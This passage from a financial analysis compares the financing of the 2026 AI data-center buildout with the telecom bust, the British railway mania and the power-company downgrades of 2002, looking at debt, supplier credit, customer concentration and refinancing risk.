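| Winstar | $6.3 billion | $42.5 million in cash and shares, and 5% of the new business | Less than 1, before lawsuits |
| Global Crossing | $12.4 billion | About $300 million in cash, $200 million in new debt and 38.5% of the shares | About 5 |
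| WorldCom | About $41 billion | New bonds and shares | About 36 for WorldCom's own bondholders |

WorldCom had committed the largest fraud, but its bondholders did best because the company had tens of millions of customers and tens of billions of dollars in yearly revenue. Winstar had far fewer customers, and when the telephone company IDT bought it in December 2001, IDT's chairman put Winstar's yearly revenue at about $200 million, according to RCR Wireless' *IDT picks up Winstar*.

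Vendor financing did not protect Lucent from Winstar's collapse. Winstar's bankruptcy case became a liquidation in January 2002, and equipment it had bought from Lucent for about $244 million sold for a small fraction of that price. In 2009, the appeals court ruled that Lucent had to return the $188.2 million from the Siemens loan, more than four times what IDT had paid for Winstar's whole business. Bankruptcy law usually lets a trustee reclaim payments that favored one creditor only if the company made them in the 90 days before filing. The period extends to a year for insiders, and the court held that Lucent was an insider because it had pushed Winstar into deals that were not in Winstar's interest. A supplier that uses its loans to control a struggling customer may therefore have to return payments it has already collected.

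The networks mostly kept working. Global Crossing came out of bankruptcy in December 2003, controlled by Singapore Technologies Telemedia. WorldCom emerged in 2004 as MCI, which Verizon bought in 2006. New owners had paid so little for the fiber that they could make money at prices that had ruined the builders, and customers had cheap capacity for years.

Level 3 continued to lose money for most of the decade but kept buying other networks. It bought Global Crossing in 2011 (Level 3 Communications' *Level 3 Reports Fourth Quarter and Full Year 2011 Results*). In 2017 CenturyLink, which already owned Qwest, bought Level 3.

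## How far the telecommunications case applies to AI

A hyperscaler in 2026 has little in common with a telecommunications start-up of 2000, because profits from advertising, software or retail pay for much of what it builds. A neocloud is much more like those start-ups, since it spends far more than it takes in and must keep raising money to finish its sites. Figures for the whole AI industry combine the two, so the last column of this table is only a rough guide.

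| | Telecommunications | AI | Safer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Investment as a share of US GDP | 0.8% a year, 1996–2003 | 2.8% a year, 2025–2032 (projected) | Telecommunications |
| Borrowers' own cash flow | Most start-ups lost money | Large at hyperscalers, negative at neoclouds after capital spending | AI, except neoclouds |
| Contracts signed before building | Companies mostly built first | $132.5 billion of contracted revenue at CoreWeave | AI |
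| Capacity in use | Under 3% of fiber's potential in 2001 | Chips are scarce and rents are rising | AI, for now |
| Life of the assets | Decades for fiber | Decades for buildings, about six years for chips | Telecommunications |
| Supplier credit | About $13 billion from three suppliers | Up to $42 billion from Broadcom to Anthropic alone | Unclear |
| Customers | Many, though carriers also sold to one another | A few companies behind most large contracts | Telecommunications |

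### Size, debt and supplier credit

Van Nieuwerburgh compares AI with several earlier buildouts. US railroads took 2.4% of GDP a year from 1865 to 1890, the interstate highways 1.6% and electrification 1.1%. He projects 2.8% for AI, based on announced and planned data centers that could add as much as 200 gigawatts in the United States between 2026 and 2032. At $41 billion per gigawatt, they would cost $8.2 trillion, which he spreads over eight years, assuming GDP grows by 5% a year.

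The result depends on developers building everything they have announced. The country had about 50 gigawatts of data centers when he wrote and another 36 under construction. If developers built only half of the 200 gigawatts, the share would fall to 1.4%. Two-thirds of the money would be spent on computing equipment that wears out quickly. The buildings and power equipment alone would cost about 0.9% of GDP a year, roughly as much as the whole telecommunications buildout.

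West (2026) testified to the US Senate Banking Committee that Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft spent $130.65 billion on data centers in the first quarter of 2026, 71% more than a year earlier. They expected to spend about $700 billion over the year, which is around 2% of US GDP, though some of it goes abroad. Telecommunications companies spent a little over 1% of GDP in 2000, their peak year.

However, AI companies have borrowed less relative to the economy than telecommunications companies did. The $1.07 trillion of AI debt that Stefan Hepp counted is a little over 3% of US GDP. The telecommunications industry owed between $650 billion and nearly $1 trillion in 2001 and 2002, or 6% to 9% of GDP at the time. Hepp's count leaves out leases that have not begun. Pimco found $822 billion of these at the hyperscalers, up from $675 billion at the end of February 2026. Adding them would bring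 AI close to 6%, but that would count some money twice, because a hyperscaler's rent often repays its landlord's loan.

Supplier credit is harder to compare. The $13 billion that Lucent, Nortel and Cisco had promised their customers by the end of 2000 equaled 11% of network operators' capital spending that year. Broadcom's $42 billion for Anthropic and the $6.9 billion that CoreWeave owes its suppliers equal 7% of what the four hyperscalers expected to spend in 2026. The true share could be lower, because Anthropic may never use the full $42 billion, or higher, because other suppliers also lend, invest and give guarantees. Pimco warns that demand that suppliers help pay for is weaker evidence than demand from businesses that find AI worth the price.

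### The case that AI is safer

Pimco, which has a stake in the matter as a lender, calls the AI boom "more disciplined and far more financeable" than the telecommunications boom. Its main point, which is easy to check, is that it expects hyperscalers to spend a smaller share of their operating cash flow on building than telecommunications companies did in the late 1990s.

That advantage has been shrinking. At the start of 2026, analysts expected the five largest hyperscalers to spend roughly $480 billion on capital projects that year. By the time Pimco wrote, they had raised that forecast to nearly $690 billion and expected $870 billion in 2027.

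Most hyperscalers could stop ordering chips and rely on income from their other businesses, whereas few telecommunications start-ups had another business. A hyperscaler that stopped building would still owe a great deal on leases and take-or-pay contracts, but it would have cash coming in to pay them.

Neoclouds have to rely on contracts. CoreWeave's $132.5 billion of contracted revenue equals nine years of revenue at its third-quarter pace, and take-or-pay terms cover nearly all of its sales. Telecommunications carriers, by contrast, usually had to find most of their customers after building their networks.

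AI also compares favorably with telecommunications because computing capacity is scarce and revenue is growing fast. The price of fiber capacity collapsed, whereas CoreWeave's prices were still rising in the third quarter of 2026. Anthropic's revenue that quarter was twelve times what it had been a year earlier.

Fast growth in traffic didn't save the fiber builders, because better equipment raised capacity even faster. Better chips and software could likewise let each data center serve many more customers. Pimco thinks efficiency gains could raise demand for computing, because people would use cheaper AI for more things. That has happened so far, but many optimistic forecasts assume rates of use that Pimco says nobody has yet seen at large scale.

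Compared with Level 3, the carrier that survived, the neocloud CoreWeave has a better business but much less time to repay its debt. Level 3 owed about four times its 2001 revenue. CoreWeave owed $47.5 billion at the end of September 2026, or 3.2 times its annualized third-quarter revenue, and its revenue was growing much faster. But most of Level 3's debt fell due at least six years later, while CoreWeave must repay nearly a quarter of its debt in 2027.

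### The case that AI is more exposed

Van Nieuwerburgh worries that chips and even buildings may become obsolete before their owners repay the debt. Level 3 could cut spending and wait because the fiber it buried in 2000 was still useful in 2008. A chip has an accounting life of about six years, so its owner can't wait out a long slump in the same way.

Repayment in installments, which most of CoreWeave's project loans require, reduces this risk as long as customers keep paying. A glut of chips would also end sooner than the fiber glut, which kept prices low for years, because surplus chips would wear out or become too expensive to run. That would help companies still in business by then, but it would do little for a borrower with a payment due in the first year of the slump.

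Schmedders, a finance professor at IMD Business School, is more concerned about how few customers there are. Microsoft's share of CoreWeave's revenue and S&P's treatment of Meta's two data center vehicles, both discussed earlier, support his concern.

Anthropic's accounts add to the concern because its customers have committed to pay it far less than it has committed to pay its suppliers. CoreWeave's contracts are much firmer than anything most carriers had, but if businesses used less AI, some customers with similar contracts could have less money to meet them. An unprofitable model developer might then be unable to pay, although a hyperscaler still could.

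The third concern is debt that outsiders can't easily see. According to Van Nieuwerburgh, Meta's debt was 25% of the book value of its capital at the end of 2025, while the Hyperion venture's debt was about 90% of its asset value. Meta's balance sheet shows neither the future rent nor the guarantee that support the venture's borrowing. Fortune (2026) carried a similar warning that investors and regulators understand the debts and exposures of AI's financing system much less well than its effect on inflation.

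Schmedders shows that the risk has spread widely. The lenders behind a $7.5 billion CoreWeave loan included CDPQ, a Canadian pension manager, and funds run by Blackstone, Magnetar and Carlyle. In August 2026 a Fidelity mutual fund held CoreWeave bonds with a face value of about $40 million, more than 1.6% of its portfolio. Shares in data center property companies have also become riskier. Van Nieuwerburgh found that they once moved about half as much as the US stock market, but by 2025 they moved about as much as the market did.

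For AI developers, hidden debt probably matters less than lenders' dependence on a single customer. Meta discloses much of what it has promised in the notes to its accounts, whereas telecommunications investors had to cope with false accounts at WorldCom and complicated ones elsewhere. But lenders who can't tell how much of their lending depends on one customer may refuse new loans to everyone connected with it, as some did in autumn 2026.

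### Gartner's $4.9 trillion gap

The research firm Gartner (2026) estimated in October that AI data center owners would need $8.5 trillion of revenue through 2030 to justify their investment. That figure covers announced capital spending, financing costs and a 12% return on the money invested (Gibson, 2026, *$3,5trn of AI infrastructure spend risks being exposed to impairment*). Gartner forecast that at most $3.6 trillion of AI revenue would be attributable to the data centers, which leaves a gap of $4.9 trillion.

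Hong (2026) reports in *The AI boom is nearly $5 trillion short of paying for itself* that Gartner's estimate is based on $7.5 trillion of capital spending from 2025 through 2030. Gartner counts only part of the revenue from AI because much of it goes to companies that sell software or models and own few data centers.

Some of the figures are hard to reconcile. If the $8.5 trillion had to repay all $7.5 trillion of spending by 2030, $1 trillion would remain for financing costs and the return, but a 12% return on an average of $3 trillion over six years would alone take about $2.2 trillion. Gartner may therefore expect owners to recover some of the later spending after 2030. Hong also reports a forecast of $4.4 trillion for all AI revenue, of which at most 30%, or about $1.3 trillion, would count toward the data centers. That is well short of $3.6 trillion, so the two figures probably cover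 different kinds of revenue or different periods.

The forecast also looks low in places. Gartner expects customers to spend $66 billion in 2027 on renting computing designed for AI, but Anthropic alone has committed to pay $70.7 billion in the twelve months to September 2027, mostly for computing and the equipment to provide it. Unless Gartner defines the market very narrowly, it has underestimated demand.

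The size of the shortfall also depends on the cutoff date. Gartner expects capital spending to approach $2 trillion in 2030, more than a quarter of the six-year total. Chips and buildings from that year will have earned very little by December. Gartner says owners might reach the 12% return by the end of 2032 at the earliest. The $4.9 trillion is therefore the shortfall at the end of 2030, and owners could still recover some of it.

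For liquidity, though, a return that arrives two years late can be as harmful as one that never arrives. Through 2030, the $3.6 trillion of revenue would fall $3.9 trillion short of capital spending, before running costs. Other businesses, shareholders and lenders would have to cover the shortfall. In an interview with Columbia Business School, Van Nieuwerburgh said, "It's very hard to get the timing right with these big buildouts." He added that buildouts often involve too much debt and that many of the investments then fail, even when the technology is valuable.

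Gartner expects that hyperscalers can carry the cost for years, but it predicts that more than 80% of neoclouds will stop operating independently by 2030, presumably through takeovers as well as bankruptcies. Although the prediction depends on the revenue forecast, which has at least one weak point, the distinction between hyperscalers and neoclouds is sound.

### Britain's railways: investors who still owed most of the money

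A telecommunications company usually received the full amount when it sold a bond. British railway companies of the 1840s sold shares for a small deposit and collected the rest in installments, known as calls, as construction went on. They could start building with a fraction of the money, but they depended on thousands of shareholders being able to pay later.

Newspapers counted 1,238 new railway projects in 1845 alone, according to *Leveraging the British Railway Mania* (Campbell, 2010). *Bubbles and Leverage* (Campbell, 2010) examines the new railway companies with shares on the London Stock Exchange, of which there were 186 at the end of 1845. Their shareholders had paid £15.6 million of the £158.0 million they had agreed to pay, enough to finance fewer than 19 of the railways in full.

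Small deposits magnified both gains and losses. Suppose an investor had paid £10 toward a £100 share and still owed £90. If investors came to expect the finished share to be worth £110, the £10 stake would be worth about £20. If they expected £90, it would be worth nothing. At the peak, the new railways' shares traded at 2.74 times what shareholders had paid in, but Campbell (2013), in *Deriving the railway mania*, estimates that fully paid shares would have traded at no more than 1.18 times their cost. Campbell argues that small deposits also let promoters finance many schemes at once.

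Railway share prices peaked in August 1845. The Bank of England raised its interest rate on October 16, and share prices began a long decline. Most of the calls on shareholders came later, and were heaviest from 1846 to 1848. Railway investment reached 6.7% of British GDP in 1847, more than twice the share of GDP that Van Nieuwerburgh projects for AI investment in the United States.

Money then became scarce for reasons that had little to do with railways. Narron and Morgan (2015), in *Crisis Chronicles*, describe how harvests failed in 1846 and Britain paid for imported food with gold. The law required the Bank of England to back new banknotes with gold or government debt. As its gold ran down, the Bank therefore raised its rate and limited its lending in April 1847, then raised the rate again in August. By the end of the panic of October 17–23, its reserve had fallen from £8 million in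 January to below £2 million. The following Monday the authorities let it issue notes without gold backing, and the panic eased.

Shareholders who were short of cash sold one railway's shares to pay the calls on another's. Campbell studied 971 calls and found that in the week of a call, a share fell by an average of 9.7% relative to other railway shares. Over five weeks the average fall was 4.7%, so about half of the first week's fall was temporary, which is consistent with forced selling. If a shareholder was two months late in paying, the company could sue or begin to take back the shares, but neither brought in cash quickly. In October 1848 several leading railways said they would not go ahead with much of their planned construction.

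Many of the railway lines also earned less than their promoters had hoped. The network grew from 2,240 miles in 1844 to 6,621 in 1850, while yearly revenue per mile fell from £3,280 to £2,080. Easier credit would have helped shareholders pay their calls, but it wouldn't have brought the railways more passengers.

The closest equivalent in AI is money that investors have promised but not yet paid, such as the conditional part of OpenAI's new capital and the sums that Google and Amazon have pledged to Anthropic. Private credit funds often collect their investors' money in installments too. A pension fund that had to pay several of these commitments at once might sell its data center bonds to raise the cash, which would lower the bonds' prices even though the borrowers had done nothing to cause the sale.

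Anthropic is better placed than the railways were because it already holds several times the cash it needs for its first year of commitments. The timing is less reassuring, because its yearly payments rise steeply after September 2027 and interest rates have recently increased. A war and expensive oil contributed to that increase, much as a bad harvest contributed to the squeeze of 1847. Such shocks can leave investors needing their money elsewhere, even when a company has forecast its own business well.

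### Power producers: a downgrade that used up cash

In the late 1990s, several US power companies borrowed to build plants and also traded electricity and gas. Their trading partners accepted a promise to pay from a company with an investment-grade rating. If the company was downgraded to junk, many contracts required it to put up cash or a bank guarantee. It then needed more money just as lenders became less willing to provide it, even if its plants were running as before.

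Williams, an Oklahoma energy company, came close to running out of cash in this way. In July 2002 it had $450 million of cash and about $700 million of available credit. Repaying the $800 million of debt due within two months would leave about $350 million. Williams had said its trading business would need another $400 million to $600 million if it was downgraded to junk, so it could have been about $50 million to $250 million short. Moody's and S&P both downgraded it to junk that week. About a week later, press reports said it had found a loan of roughly $1 billion.

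Part of Williams' trouble came from the telecommunications bust. Williams had spun off its communications business in 2001 but still guaranteed some of that business's debt. When the business filed for bankruptcy in April 2002, Williams no longer controlled it but still had to account for the guarantee.

Downgrades also drove away customers. Other companies would no longer sign long contracts with Williams or its competitor Dynegy, and Dynegy gave up trading four months after it lost its investment-grade rating. The rating agency Fitch made 113 downgrades and four upgrades in the sector in 2002, according to Risk.net's *Fitch predicts more gloom for US energy companies*. In half of its rating actions, Fitch lowered a company's rating because of trouble elsewhere in its corporate group.

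Most of the companies survived. Fitch thought that fewer than 15% of those it covered faced a near-term threat to their liquidity. IJGlobal's *Mind the gap* describes how companies including AES, Dynegy and Williams avoided bankruptcy in the first half of 2003, largely by postponing debts that would soon fall due. It also counted Mirant among the survivors, but Mirant filed for bankruptcy on July 14, 2003, because it couldn't restructure its debt. In October 2002, Mirant had said that a downgrade might require it to post about $300 million of collateral, which its $1.7 billion of liquidity could cover. Collateral calls can start a crisis, but large debts falling due are usually more dangerous.

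NRG Energy's bankruptcy shows how differently lenders to the same corporate group can fare. In July, NRG Energy (2002) announced that Moody's had cut its unsecured debt by four notches, from Baa3 to B1. By November it was skipping a $9.6 million interest payment (NRG Energy, 2002), a tiny amount compared with the $9.4 billion of debt in its annual report. The company filed for bankruptcy in May 2003 and emerged on December 5. NRG Energy (2003) said it had eliminated more than $6 billion of corporate debt and other claims. It still had about $4.4 billion of project debt but only $510 million of corporate debt. CoreWeave's bondholders are in a position much like that of NRG's corporate creditors.

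A downgrade to junk is a smaller threat to the largest AI companies, which are rated many notches above it, and to CoreWeave, whose bonds are already junk. The risk is greater for companies rated just above junk that have signed long power contracts or agreements like AEP Ohio's. Even without a rating trigger, neoclouds could face a similar sudden demand for cash if a late building led to a prepayment refund and a failed coverage test at the same time.

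### What would decide the comparison

In *The AI Boom Is Becoming a Credit Bet* (July 2026), Bazilian listed four things that investors still didn't know: how fully companies would use the new capacity, how much cash it would generate, how much debt the market could absorb and whether sites would get power. Since then, only the market's ability to absorb debt has had a real test, in the autumn's credit squeeze, and the result was mixed.

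The comparison depends mostly on whether the final customers will pay enough. Anthropic's third-quarter revenue of $16.96 billion was slightly less than the $17.7 billion a quarter it must pay on average in the first year of its commitments. After that, the average rises to about $29 billion a quarter through the end of 2030. Anthropic's quarterly revenue and the amount its customers commit to in advance would show whether it is keeping up. Up-to-date audited accounts from OpenAI, with its computing payments listed by year, would be just as useful. If model developers' revenue leveled off while these payments kept rising, the contracts behind many data centers would start to look like overestimates of demand, as the traffic forecasts of 1998 were.

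Lenders could also ask how heavily each customer uses each type of chip it rents. Customers that use their chips heavily would be likely to renew. If customers were using their chips lightly while large numbers of new ones were being delivered, the situation would resemble the unused fiber of 2001, even if every customer was still paying its bill.

Settling the dispute over how long chips keep earning will require data from contract renewals in an ordinary market. In the earlier example, a borrower needed new customers to pay at least 65% of the original price in the fourth year. Many of the contracts behind CoreWeave's newest loans will end in about 2029, and some older contracts will end sooner. If rents stayed above 65% of the original price after the shortage eased, that would answer the strongest objection to lending against chips.

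Neoclouds will face their first severe test of refinancing in 2027. The useful measure of their readiness is the share of that year's repayments and unavoidable spending that lenders, customers and suppliers have already agreed in writing to fund.

Companies already have the information that could settle the questions about concentration and hidden debt. Each large tenant or guarantor could publish the most it might owe under leases and guarantees each year, and what would trigger each payment. Lenders could then add up their exposure to Meta, Google or Broadcom across all their deals. Schmedders' concern would be much less serious if the largest payments fell in different years and under different conditions, but if many would fall due in the same slump, the guarantees would be worth less than lenders have assumed.
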